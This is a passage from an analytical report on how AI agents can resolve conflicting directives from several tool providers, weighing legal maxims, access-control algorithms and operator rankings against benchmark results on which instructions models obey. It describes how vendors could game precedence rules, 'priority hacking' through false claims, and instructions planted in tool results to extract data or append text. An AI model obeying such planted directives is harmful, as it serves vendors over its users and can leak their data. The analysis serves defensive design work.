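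The document store's instruction never to send content to another service also extends beyond its own tools. The lease belongs to the firm, so the store's vendor has a weaker claim over it than a publisher has over licensed text. The instruction is still useful as information, because it suggests that stored documents may be confidential. That gives the agent another reason to keep the lease out of the log. The agent should open the lease, save the summary in the document store and send neither to the tracker. It could mention in its answer that it didn't log the work.

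The agent can keep the lease private in this case without ranking the document store above the tracker. If the user had asked the agent to email the lease to the firm's lawyer, the agent would normally do so despite the store's directive, because the firm can decide who sees its own lease. The agent might first mention the restriction in case it reflects a policy the user has forgotten. If the employer required full logs of all work on contracts, the agent would have to log the summary too, unless the employer also had a confidentiality rule. In that case, the employer's own instructions would conflict, and someone at the firm would need to decide between them.

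### Two providers on one level

Limiting each provider's authority to its own service removes many conflicts, because the agent need not follow demands that go beyond that limit. Conflicts can still arise when every provider stays within it. Suppose an airline's tool description includes "Book the hotel before using this tool", and a hotel chain's includes "Book the flight before using this tool". Each company sets a condition on its own service, perhaps to reduce cancellations. If the user asks for a flight and a hotel from these two companies, the agent can't meet both conditions.

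An instruction hierarchy ranks sources, and one source prevails over another only if it ranks higher. If rank depends only on the kind of source, all tool providers rank equally, so the hierarchy doesn't determine which provider's condition the agent should break when two conflict. This is true whether the hierarchy gives tool descriptions the full authority of the system message or none.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach of Wallace and colleagues to five levels and penalises more severe violations more heavily. The extra levels would help with a conflict between the airline and the hotel only if the two providers were assigned to different levels.

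An agent can sometimes rank providers by who connected them, for example when an employer connected the airline and an employee added the hotel, but often one person has connected both. OpenAI's 2025 rule that a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level doesn't clearly apply, since a host can put both providers' tool descriptions in a single message. The agent could ask the user, who has authority over the booking, but a host that wants the agent to work unattended needs another rule for choosing between providers of equal rank.

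## Rules for deciding between providers of equal standing

When two providers of equal rank make conflicting demands, the agent needs a precedence rule. Lawyers, security engineers and researchers who study groups of software agents have all written such rules. Most of these rules assume the demands come from one legal system or organisation, so they need testing before anyone applies them to independent companies. The four test cases below use invented directives, and the first is the lease example.

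| Case | One provider's directive | Another provider's directive | The user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Tracker: log every action, with its content. | Document store: never send content to another service. | Summarise the lease and file the summary. |
| First call | Notes tool: call this tool before any other. | Security scanner: call this tool before any other. | Arrange a team meeting. |
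| Coding guides | Database company: indent Python code with tabs. | Testing company: indent Python code with four spaces. | Write a Python script that queries the database. |
| Deletion | File store: ask the user before permanently deleting files. | Workflow tool: finish every task without asking questions. | Free up some disk space. |

### Three legal maxims

Lawyers resolve many conflicts between rules with three maxims: follow the rule from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the later rule (*lex posterior*), or the more specific rule (*lex specialis*). Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) report in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* that designers of multi-agent systems, in which several programs act under norms, commonly use the same three maxims.

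The higher-source maxim cannot settle conflicts between providers of equal rank. A designer could rank them by reputation, though *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) notes that this requires a measure of trust for every source. Reputation can also favour the wrong directive. If a famous company makes the workflow tool and a small one makes the file store, the agent would follow the workflow tool and delete files without asking, although the user probably wants the file store's warning. A vendor could exploit the rule by buying good reviews or giving its server a better-known company's name.

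In the later-rule maxim, "later" can mean either when a vendor wrote its text or where the text appears in the context. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses position as a tie-break. It tags each instruction with a privilege number and tells the model to follow the instruction with the lower number, or the one that appears later if the numbers are equal. With this tie-break, the results in all four test cases depend on the order in which the host happens to list the tools. For example, the lease stays private if the tracker's description comes before the document store's, but goes into the log if the host reverses them.

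If the later instruction wins, a provider could exploit the rule by putting its instruction in a tool result, which arrives after the descriptions loaded at the start. If the most recent publication date decides instead, the provider could republish its description daily. Models also don't reliably follow the later text. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that the first of two conflicting lines in a single message usually prevailed.

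Preferring the later rule makes sense when both rules have the same author, because people change their minds. *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a set of conclusions by the United Nations' International Law Commission, similarly treats the preference for the later treaty as strongest between treaties that share institutions or aims. When a state makes incompatible treaties with two different partners, it has a duty to each, and the Commission concluded that no general rule can determine which treaty the state should carry out. Likewise, a vendor's new description should replace its own old one, but it shouldn't override a competitor's just because it is newer.

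Under the more-specific maxim, one directive is more specific than another if the other covers all the same situations and more. Joyce gives an example from Horty, in which one rule forbids eating with your fingers and another tells you to eat asparagus with them. The asparagus rule prevails for asparagus, and the ban still covers all other food. The Commission justifies the maxim by arguing that a specific rule often takes better account of the circumstances. The maxim works in the deletion case because the warning covers only permanent deletions, while the workflow tool's directive covers every task. The warning therefore prevails, and the agent asks.

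Preferring the more specific instruction doesn't resolve the conflict between the two demands to go first or between the two Python guides, because the instructions in each pair are equally broad. In the lease case, the result depends on whether we compare actions or services. The document store's ban covers fewer actions, since it applies only to those involving stored documents, while the tracker's demand is to log every action. But the tracker's demand covers fewer services, since it concerns only one, while the ban covers all other services.

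Vendors could also exploit this maxim by writing narrow exceptions. The workflow tool's vendor might add "when deleting files to free up disk space, don't ask", which is more specific than the file store's warning. The Commission allows a general rule to prevail if the special rule would frustrate the general rule's purpose or harm third parties. An agent could apply the same safeguard to the file store's warning, which is meant to prevent accidental loss, but it would then be relying on its own judgment as well as the maxim.

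Some legal systems apply the maxims in sequence. In the Vatican's canon law, a particular decree prevails over a general one in the matters it expressly covers. If two decrees are equally particular or equally general, the later one modifies the earlier to the extent that they conflict. This sequence would settle the first-call and coding cases, but only by the order of the host's list. The Commission didn't adopt a fixed sequence for treaties and let the choice between specificity and time depend on context.

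### Norm conflicts in multi-agent systems

Researchers on multi-agent systems have turned these maxims into procedures that a program can run. In their work, a norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. In one of Joyce's examples, which resembles the lease case, a shop worker must keep company information confidential but must also share information about a joint project with a partner company.

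Joyce represents each norm as a point and draws a line between any two that conflict. A program then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, so all the norms of one colour are compatible. It keeps the group with the most important norms, according to whichever policy the designer chooses, including any of the three maxims.

A later version of the method adds curtailment, in which one norm supersedes another without eliminating it. For the lease, this would again produce a log that omits the documents' text.

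The lines join only pairs of norms, so the method misses loops such as A before B, B before C and C before A, and the agent would keep all three norms. If a policy adds up the importance of the norms in each group, a provider could also exploit it by splitting one demand into ten sentences.

Olson and colleagues question whether specificity resolves conflicts at all. Suppose someone says "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning". These statements don't conflict, because the listener can cook something else, and the ban applies because nothing opposes it. The researchers therefore call the maxim that the more specific rule wins a "red herring". In their logic, when an obligation and a prohibition do conflict, the later one prevails where they overlap.

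The tracker's instruction to "log every action" differs from the order to cook because an agent can't satisfy it by logging some other action. The document store's ban conflicts with this instruction, so in this logic the result would depend on which directive came later. That suits the researchers' example of a sister who changes her mind about wanting help in the kitchen, but not a conflict between two companies. The researchers leave merging norms from different people and institutions to future work.

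*Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) also treats conflicts between distinct systems of norms separately. It uses a classification by Hamner Hill that puts them in their own category, "normative competition", and analyses only the other two. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) observes that agents belong to a single system of norms only in an ideal case. A commuter, for example, follows both traffic law and informal driving etiquette. A community can rank its norms only if it can agree on how to resolve conflicts between them, and tool providers have made no such agreement.

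### Each provider governs only its own tool

Lawyers resolve conflicts between separate legal systems with a different set of rules, called conflict of laws or private international law. *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws?* (2012) contrasts these rules with maxims such as *lex posterior*, which scholars can apply more easily if they treat international law as one system. In a cross-border dispute, a court typically first decides which country's law applies. If the dispute is over a house, that is often the law of the place where the house stands.

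The equivalent rule for an agent is that a provider's directive applies only to the use of that provider's own tool. The argument from delegation supports the same limit. Neither demand to go first would bind the agent, because each restricts when the agent can call other companies' tools. The Python guides wouldn't bind it either, because the script belongs to the user, so the agent would follow the existing project's style. The file store's warning would still apply because it concerns the file store's own deletions, and the workflow tool's vendor couldn't override it. In the lease case, neither directive would bind the agent, but it has other reasons to keep the lease private.

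The rule gives sensible results in all four cases, but a vendor could get around it by adding features to its tool. If the database company added a code editor to its server, its style guide would govern everything the agent wrote in that editor. A vendor could also turn a demand about other tools into a condition for using its own tool, for example by making a security scanner reject any file that another tool has already opened. The rule also can't settle a conflict between two legitimate conditions, as when the airline and the hotel chain each want the other booking made first.

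### The most restrictive directive wins

Computer security already has well-developed methods for combining rules from several authors. Organisations use XACML, a standard language published by the standards body OASIS, to write policies about who may do what with their data. A program checks a request against each policy and gets one of four results: Permit, Deny, Not applicable or Indeterminate, which usually means that the check could not be completed. A combining algorithm then turns these results into one. The 2024 draft of XACML 4.0 gives the example of personal information whose owner sets some of the disclosure rules, while the company that holds it sets others.

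XACML 3.0 includes these four algorithms:

- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any policy does.
- Permit-overrides returns Permit if any policy does.
- First-applicable goes through the policies in their listed order and returns the first Permit or Deny.
- Only-one-applicable returns the result of the single policy that applies, or Indeterminate if more than one applies.

The table gives the outcomes for two policies, with policy A first in the list.

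| Policy A | Policy B | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Only-one-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Not applicable | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

In the lease case, the request is to send the lease text to the tracker. The tracker's policy permits this and the document store's policy denies it. Under deny-overrides the text is not sent, under permit-overrides it is, and under first-applicable the policy listed first decides. Only-one-applicable gives no decision when more than one policy applies, even if the policies agree. The draft of XACML 4.0 drops this algorithm, though it lets users define their own.

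XACML also covers policies that a program can't evaluate. If one policy permits a request and another that might have denied it can't be evaluated, deny-overrides returns Indeterminate instead of Permit. An agent could treat a vendor's ambiguous ban the same way and wait to act until it knows what the ban covers.

"The most restrictive directive wins" amounts to deny-overrides. The usual argument for it is that an agent can carry out a wrongly delayed action later, but can't take back a wrongful disclosure. This argument supports the result in the lease case, where one provider demands an action and another forbids it.

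The rule fails when both providers demand something, because each demand forbids the alternatives. If two providers each require their own tool to be called first, every possible first call breaks at least one directive, so the agent can't call anything. The two Python guides together forbid tabs and spaces, so the agent can't indent a line. In the deletion case, the agent may not delete files without asking, and it may not ask, so it deletes nothing and the disk stays full.

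Deny-overrides also gives every provider a veto over its competitors. A document store's vendor could write "for security, never open these files in another company's editor", and the agent would obey even if every other provider objected. This instruction resembles a genuine privacy rule, so a host can't reject it on its wording alone. Under permit-overrides, a vendor can instead override everyone else's protections by granting itself permission.

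### A fixed order set by the operator

An operator can rank the providers before the agent starts. When directives conflict, the agent follows the highest-ranked provider involved. This resembles the first-applicable rule, except that someone with authority has chosen the order deliberately. An auditor can therefore work out the outcome of each test case in advance.

The drawback is that one order has to cover every subject. A firm that wants complete records might put the tracker at the top, and the agent would then log the lease. If it puts the document store at the top, log entries that involve stored documents lose their content. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, makes a similar argument about conflicts between a user's saved preferences and a developer's skill files. An agent that always follows the skill files can't adapt to unusual cases. One that always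 follows saved preferences may ignore a security patch because the user once did things differently.

The operator could rank the providers separately for each subject, putting the document store first on confidentiality and the testing company first on code style. This would avoid many bad results, but the operator would have to anticipate the subjects and decide which one each instruction belongs to.

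A vendor at the top of the list could exploit its position by adding new demands later, since they would outrank everyone else's. Other vendors would have a reason to pay for a higher place or to sell their tools through a company that already has one. The model also has to follow the order, and Zhang and colleagues found that leading models were only about 40% accurate on tasks with up to 12 ranks.

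### Rules that run outside the model

Software can apply some precedence rules before the model sees any text. Stacklok's *Tool aggregation and conflict resolution* describes a gateway in the company's ToolHive software that presents tools from several MCP servers to the host as one set. If GitHub and the project tracker Jira both offer a tool named `create_issue`, the operator can choose among three settings.

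| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefix (the default) | The gateway keeps both tools, as `github_create_issue` and `jira_create_issue`. |
| Priority | The gateway keeps the tool from the server that comes first in the operator's list and drops the other. |
| Manual | The operator must supply overrides for all the conflicting tools, or the gateway won't start. |

These settings are ordinary code, so a vendor can't change the result with persuasive wording. They determine which tool a name refers to, but they don't check whether the tools' descriptions contradict each other. The notes tool and the security scanner have different names, so the model would receive both demands to go first under any of the three settings. The same is true of the directives from the tracker and the document store.

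The priority setting can remove contradictory guidance by accident, because dropping a tool also drops its description. But the user may need the dropped tool, since creating an issue in GitHub doesn't create one in Jira. Stacklok warns operators to make sure they intend to drop tools before using the setting in production. The manual setting is the most cautious. Like only-one-applicable, it leaves the decision to a person, but that person decides before any user is waiting.

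The gateway also lets operators hide tools and replace their descriptions, which can resolve contradictory guidance. In the lease case, the firm could remove the logging sentence from the description of `tracker_log`. But someone would have to notice the conflict first, and the tracker's vendor could still repeat the demand in a tool result. The replacement description could also lack a warning that the vendor added later.

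### The course that best serves the user

A host could instead tell the model to treat the providers' directives as advice and choose whatever best serves the user's request. The agent would first look for an interpretation that satisfies every provider. Under what the International Law Commission calls harmonisation, lawyers should likewise interpret several norms on one issue as compatible as far as they can. For example, the workflow tool's ban on questions might cover only unnecessary ones, and the "content" that the tracker requires might mean a brief description of each action, without the text of the lease.

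When no such reading exists, the agent considers what the user needs. It would match the Python script to the project's existing code and ask before deleting files that the user might miss. It would call the calendar to arrange the meeting, and use the notes tool or the scanner only if that helped. These results are good, but they depend on the model's judgment, so the operator can't predict them as reliably as with a fixed order. Vendors could also exploit the rule with persuasive claims, such as that users who log everything recover lost work faster.

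*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's preferences as a "priority graph". Each instruction or value is a point, and an arrow runs from *A*₁ to *A*₂ if the model puts *A*₁ first in the context *C*, that is, if *M*(*D*, *A*₁, *C*) > *M*(*D*, *A*₂, *C*). Here *D* is the model's decision, and *M* measures how strongly that decision favours an instruction or value. The paper doesn't define *M* but suggests that it could use the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. It presents the graph as a way of thinking about priorities and doesn't measure one for any model.

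Priorities between instructions depend on the user, the earlier conversation, the time and information from tools, so they are less stable than a strict hierarchy such as system prompt over user over retrieved text. A novelist may want creativity to outrank factual accuracy, while a researcher wants the reverse. Some of this variation is desirable, such as when a regulator requires a firm to keep full logs.

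Context becomes a problem when someone writes it to change the model's priorities, a tactic Tang and colleagues call "priority hacking". In their example, a user claims to be a journalist exposing a company that dumps toxic waste, and asks for a deceptive email to obtain the company's documents. The user tells this story to make the model put justice ahead of its safety rules. In the deletion case, a tool provider could similarly return a false warning that the disk is about to fail, making speed seem more important than confirmation.

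The graph can also contain cycles. Suppose an agent choosing its first call prefers the scanner to the notes tool, the notes tool to the tracker, and the tracker to the scanner. No tool beats both of the others. If the agent compares two tools and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which two it compares first.

| First comparison | Winner | Final comparison | Tool called first |
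|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and notes tool | Scanner | Scanner and tracker | Tracker |
| Notes tool and tracker | Notes tool | Notes tool and scanner | Scanner |
| Tracker and scanner | Tracker | Tracker and notes tool | Notes tool |

If comparisons between providers form a cycle, anyone who controls the order of the comparisons can choose the winner. A single ranking from the operator avoids this, because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

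Tang and colleagues propose countering priority hacking by having agents check important claims against trusted outside sources and return to a safe default order if a claim is false. An agent can easily check how much disk space is left but would struggle to verify a vendor's claim about its own service. In an agent with many providers, the outside source might also belong to one of the vendor's competitors. For ethical conflicts with no accepted answer, Tang and colleagues leave open whether a model should refuse, present several views or let users set its priorities beforehand.

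### Stopping to ask the user

An agent can also stop and let the user decide. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a sample prompt for conflicts that the model can't resolve from the available information. Under that prompt, the model should not comply with the lower-priority request and should "ask for clarification or state the limitation". When providers have equal standing, neither request has lower priority, so only the second part applies.

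Asking the user helps only if the user can answer. The user in the lease case probably knows whether colleagues may see the lease, and a programmer can choose between tabs and spaces once and have the host remember the answer. But someone arranging a meeting has no reason to care whether a notes tool or a scanner runs first. In the deletion case, asking also breaks the workflow tool's directive, so an agent that asks has already sided with the file store. That is probably the right choice, since an unnecessary question does much less harm than a lost file.

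Users who are asked too often may approve everything without reading, and an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. A vendor could also exploit the rule by banning the use of its data with a competitor's product. The agent would then question the user every time it tried to use the two together, and the user might stop using the competitor's product. To prevent this, a host could store the user's answer or ignore bans that extend beyond the vendor's own tool.

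If the agent doesn't ask, it can still report what it decided. In 89% of Pandey's runs, the agent didn't mention the contradiction, so a host that wants such reports probably has to request them.

### Using the rules in sequence

Each rule fails in some cases, but a host can combine several, as canon law does with two of the maxims. One reasonable sequence has four steps.

1. Look for a course of action that satisfies every directive on a fair reading.
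2. Set aside any directive that goes beyond its provider's own tool.
3. Apply the operator's order if it covers the subject.
4. Otherwise, choose what best serves the user if the agent can undo the choice, and ask if it can't.

The agent first tries to reconcile the instructions, because then it doesn't have to choose between providers. If that fails, it applies each provider's instructions only to that provider's own tool. This rule comes before the operator's ranking of providers so that a highly ranked vendor can't control other companies' tools. In the lease case, the agent could apply the first rule by logging a brief description of its work, provided that the description reveals nothing confidential.

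With the airline and the hotel chain, the agent would first check whether it can hold a room without paying. If it can, and the airline accepts a hold as a booking, the agent can meet both companies' conditions by holding the room, booking the flight and then confirming the room. If it can't hold a room, the second step doesn't help, because each condition concerns the provider's own service. Unless the operator has ranked the two companies, the agent should ask the user before it pays for anything. The user might prefer a hotel that doesn't require the flight first.

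## Which directive models follow in practice

A precedence rule works only if the model follows it. In October 2026, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava published *Position, Role or Label?*, a detailed test of which instruction models follow when several conflict. They scored 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their benchmark, WhoWins, doesn't include conflicts between two tool providers, but it shows that whether a model follows an instruction depends heavily on how the instruction reaches it.

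Most other benchmarks test whether a model follows a higher-ranked source over a lower-ranked one. If the model ignores the system prompt, it is hard to tell why, because a system prompt comes first in the context, has the system role and reads like a policy, and any of these could affect the result. WhoWins separates the effects of position, role and label by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it is delivered.

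### How the experiments work

Each of the 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. There are 240 scenarios for each of four choices: the first tool to call, the place to save a file, the format of the answer and the order of three steps. Another 120 concern whether to carry out an action or decline it. In one format scenario, the model must write account data, and each of the five instructions requires a different style for the field names, such as `camelCase` or `snake_case`. The style shows which instruction the model followed, so a program can score the reply without another model as judge.

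The instructions come from five sources. The operator's policy and a repository's configuration share the system message (on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the developer message). The user's instruction and a note saved from an earlier session arrive in separate user messages, and a tool result arrives under the tool role. All except the user's instruction carry a label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment."

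| Experiment | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Ladder | Which two, three or five sources conflict, and in what order |
| Operator | Whether the operator's text is in the system message or a user message, and whether it comes first or last |
| Boundary | Whether two instructions share a message |
| Context | Whether instructions stand alone or inside realistic text |
| Agreement | How many sources ask for the same thing |
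| Load | How many instructions and conflicts there are |
| Tiers | Which priority number each instruction carries |

The Operator experiment measured the effects of role and position separately. The researchers put the operator's sentence in the real system message, then put the same sentence, with the same label, at the same point in a user message. Any difference in how often the model follows it comes from the change of message and role. To measure the effect of position, they kept the role the same and moved the sentence from first to last.

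The models were five sizes of Qwen 3, seven of Qwen 3.5 and two of gpt-oss. The researchers ran each Qwen model with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The gpt-oss models always reason, so there were 26 combinations of model and mode. Unless noted otherwise, the WhoWins percentages below are shares of "decided" replies, those that followed an instruction from exactly one source. This excludes, for example, replies that asked a question or gave an answer nobody requested.

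### Order within and between messages

When two conflicting instructions shared a message, every model followed the first more often, in 72% to 95% of decided replies. When the same two instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first in only 23% to 63%. For Qwen3-14B with thinking turned off, separating the instructions lowered the first one's share from 85% to 26%, so the model usually followed the second.

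| Share of decided replies | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions in the task's message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two instructions in the system message | 64–76% | 77–89% | 67–71% |
| First of two instructions in separate user messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's instruction, sent first, against a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

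The position of the task also affects which instruction a model follows. Qwen 3 followed the later instruction 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both instructions came before the task. The researchers suggest that a model may read an instruction after the task as a correction to it.

These patterns are unlikely to be accidents of a few scenarios. The researchers split the scenarios into two halves, looked for some of the patterns in one half and tested them on the other. In both halves, for all 26 combinations, the first instruction had an advantage when the instructions were in the same message, and a smaller advantage when they were in separate messages.

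### How much the system role protects an instruction

Under an instruction hierarchy, the operator's policy should take priority over instructions from the user, a tool or a saved note. When the policy came first, every Qwen model followed the competing instruction in most conflicts, while both gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the system message above the developer message and the developer message above the user's, which probably explains part of the difference. The two families also use different chat formats, so training may not be the only cause.

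The gpt-oss result also depends on whether the count includes replies in which the models took no action. These made up 18% to 23% of usable replies, most often because the models asked for missing content. With them included, the larger gpt-oss model followed the operator in 51% of usable replies and the smaller in 35%, compared with about 30% for the largest Qwen 3.5 model.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's instruction won less often from the system role than the same labelled text did from a user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations. This may be because the models' chat formats put tool definitions in the system or developer message, next to the operator's policy. The format tasks offered no tools of their own, and no combination showed a clear drop in those tasks. On gpt-oss, the developer role raised the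 operator's share by 11 to 26 percentage points in the other kinds of task.

Sending the operator's message after the conflicting one raised the share of cases in which the model followed the operator by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. Qwen 3.5 accepts a system message only at the start, so an operator can't send one later. Text from tools that arrives after the operator's message may gain the same advantage from its position.

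Most WhoWins instructions are a single line, which makes a policy unusually easy to notice. The Context experiment put each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. The operator's share then fell from 85% to 70% on the larger gpt-oss model and from 76% to 46% on the smaller one. On Qwen models, the share rose in some combinations and fell in others.

User instructions prevailed over tool results in 53% to 79% of decided replies. Part of this preference for user instructions exists without any conflict, because even when nothing opposed an instruction, the models were up to 25 percentage points less likely to carry it out if it came from a tool instead of a user.

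Support from a second source helped about as much as that source's separate strength would suggest. In the Agreement experiment, the sources formed two camps of unequal size, and the larger camp won in 66% to 75% of decided replies, compared with a forecast of 68% to 69% based on each source's separate strength. A provider that repeats a demand in its tool description, server instructions and results may improve its chances of being followed, though the experiment didn't test repetition by a single provider.

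### What this could mean for rival tool descriptions

Hosts often load several vendors' tool descriptions into one system message. WhoWins suggests that when two of them conflict, the one listed first may have an advantage. This is an inference, because none of the tool descriptions in WhoWins gave the model a reason to prefer one tool. The nearest comparison is between the operator's policy and the repository's configuration, which shared the system message. The operator's policy prevailed in 64% to 89% of decided replies.

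In the lease example, the tracker's description comes before the document store's, so this pattern would favour logging the lease. It would also work against the tie-break in Zhang and colleagues' prompt, which favours the later of two equally ranked instructions.

The effect may well be smaller for real vendors. The conflicting lines in WhoWins were short and close together, whereas two tool descriptions may be thousands of words apart, in a machine-readable format. In the Context experiment, the realistic texts always arrived in separate messages, so the study does not show how order matters inside one long, realistic system message.

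A vendor's tool description can also conflict with a rival's tool result, which arrives later and in a separate message. The results for the operator's policy suggest that a Qwen model would tend to follow the result, while gpt-oss would tend to follow the description. If so, a firm that switched its agent from one model to the other could change which vendor's instruction the agent follows, even if neither vendor changed its text. A host that began loading descriptions later could have a similar effect, because a description that once came first would arrive in the middle of the task.

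A developer can check whether the order of tool descriptions affects which instruction an agent follows by swapping two descriptions and running the same task several times. If the agent's behaviour reverses too, its choice depends on the order in which the host lists the descriptions, not on what the vendors wrote.

### Forecasting a larger conflict from pairs

Testing every combination of providers takes too long, so a developer might test them in pairs and try to predict what happens when three or more conflict. Luce's choice axiom, a rule from mathematical psychology, makes this possible under one assumption: the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are present. Each option *i* then has a strength *v*ᵢ, and the probability that it wins in a set *S* is its share of the total strength:

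*P*(*i* wins in *S*) = *v*ᵢ / Σ *v*ⱼ, with the sum taken over every option *j* in *S*.

Suppose providers A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1.

| Providers in conflict | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | – |
| A and C | 75% | – | 25% |
| B and C | – | 67% | 33% |
| A, B and C | 50% | 33% | 17% |

A developer can also estimate the strengths from pairwise tests. If the model follows A over B in 60% of replies, the odds are 3 to 2, and if it follows B over C in 67%, the odds are about 2 to 1. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit both results, so the developer can forecast the last row without running the three-way test.

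The forecast fails if the odds depend on which other providers are present. Suppose half of an agent's replies rank the providers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each provider beats each of the others in half the replies, so Luce's rule assigns them equal strengths and predicts that each will win a third of the three-way conflicts. But A and C each win half, and B never wins. This could happen if an agent sometimes favours the first description in a list and sometimes the last. Paired tests would not reveal that the middle provider loses whenever both of its rivals are installed.

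Testing more pairs of conflicting directives doesn't show which one a model will follow when three conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* gives an example of two models that follow the same directive in every pair but different ones when given all three.

| Ranking | Share of the first model's replies | Share of the second model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
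| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

When A and B conflict, both models follow each equally often, and when either conflicts with C, both models follow it over C in 70% of replies. But when all three are present, the first model follows A in 50% of replies and B in 20%, while the second follows A in 20% and B in 50%. Luce's rule, fitted to the pairwise results, predicts 41% for A, 41% for B and 18% for C for both models.

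The researchers tested how well results from pairs of sources could forecast conflicts among three and five sources. They scored each forecast on a scale where 0% is no better than giving every source the same chance, and 100% matches how often each source actually won in each order. A forecast that used the order of the instructions and the position of the task scored 60% to 76% on Qwen 3, 19% to 62% on Qwen 3.5 and 6% to 32% on gpt-oss. A forecast based on order alone clearly improved in 15 of the 26 combinations when the researchers added a strength for each source, as in Luce's rule.

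Even someone who knew how often each source won in a given order could have predicted the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies. The remaining variation came from the scenario, the task's position and chance. A developer who sees one provider win in a single run can therefore infer little about the next run.

### Whether models keep to a declared ranking

An operator can try to override these tendencies by stating which source ranks higher. In the Tiers experiment, each of two conflicting instructions carried a priority number from 1 to 6, and the system message gave precedence to lower numbers. Models followed this rule in 51% to 99% of decided replies. Thinking raised this rate for most Qwen models, by up to 26 percentage points.

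Qwen3.5-27B with thinking did best, following the rule in 98.5% of decided replies but only 87% of all usable ones. The smaller gpt-oss model followed it in 92% of decided replies and 48% of usable ones. No model followed the rule in at least 95% of usable replies, even though each conflict involved only two instructions and the rule was explicit.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, ManyIH, is harder and includes proprietary models. In its coding tasks, a model must solve a short Python problem while following style instructions on things like indentation and quotation marks. Each problem has 12 style instructions, with an average of 9.8 conflicts, and every instruction has a priority number. The remaining tasks come from 46 real agents. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

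These scores understate how well the models handle any single conflict, because one mistake fails the whole task. A coding task has six winning style instructions on average. A model that handled each of them correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right in about 40% of tasks. Still, errors compound in the same way for an agent that must follow many ranked instructions at once.

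Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of ranks while keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between the easiest version, with six ranks and no conflicts, and the hardest, with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts. So at least part of the difficulty came from working out which instructions applied rather than from following them.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on these tasks when the researchers replaced ranks such as 1, 2 and 3 with scores where the highest number wins. When the researchers changed those scores slightly but kept their order, GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16% of tasks, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

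### Results on proprietary models

WhoWins tested only open-weight models. Companies that sell access to proprietary models may train them differently or add instructions hidden from customers. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, 19 of them proprietary, on two kinds of conflict. In one, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In the other, the user makes an ordinary request, but a tool result contains an instruction that the user never gave. For example, a shopping assistant might look up a product whose description contains an instruction to answer in another language.

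The table gives the share of tests in which a model kept to the higher-ranked instruction.

| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best proprietary models from early 2026 almost always kept to the user's request when a tool result contained conflicting instructions. A model can follow system prompts well and still follow such instructions from tools, as Grok did. Proprietary models averaged 79% in the tool tests, compared with 56% for open-weight ones.

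How often models followed instructions in tool results also depended on the type of instruction. On average, models resisted 80% of attempts to make them disclose information and 78% of attempts to trigger an unauthorised action, but only half of the instructions about the form of the answer and 46% of the instructions to append text. A vendor trying to add its own line to every answer would therefore have had a better chance than one trying to get the user's files, except with a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted every attempt.

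A detailed warning in the system prompt about instructions in tool results raised the average score from 63% to 76%. It helped some models far more than others. Grok 4.20 improved from 31% to 89%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at nearly the same level, reached only 35%.

A perfect score in these tests doesn't show that a model handles providers' instructions well, because the tool results contained either an instruction the model should ignore or no such instruction. A model that ignored every instruction from a tool would pass the conflict tests, but it might also ignore a travel company's useful advice to retry with a later date. The benchmark also places the conflicting text in tool results, so it doesn't test how these models treat demands in tool descriptions.

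### Training models to follow the hierarchy

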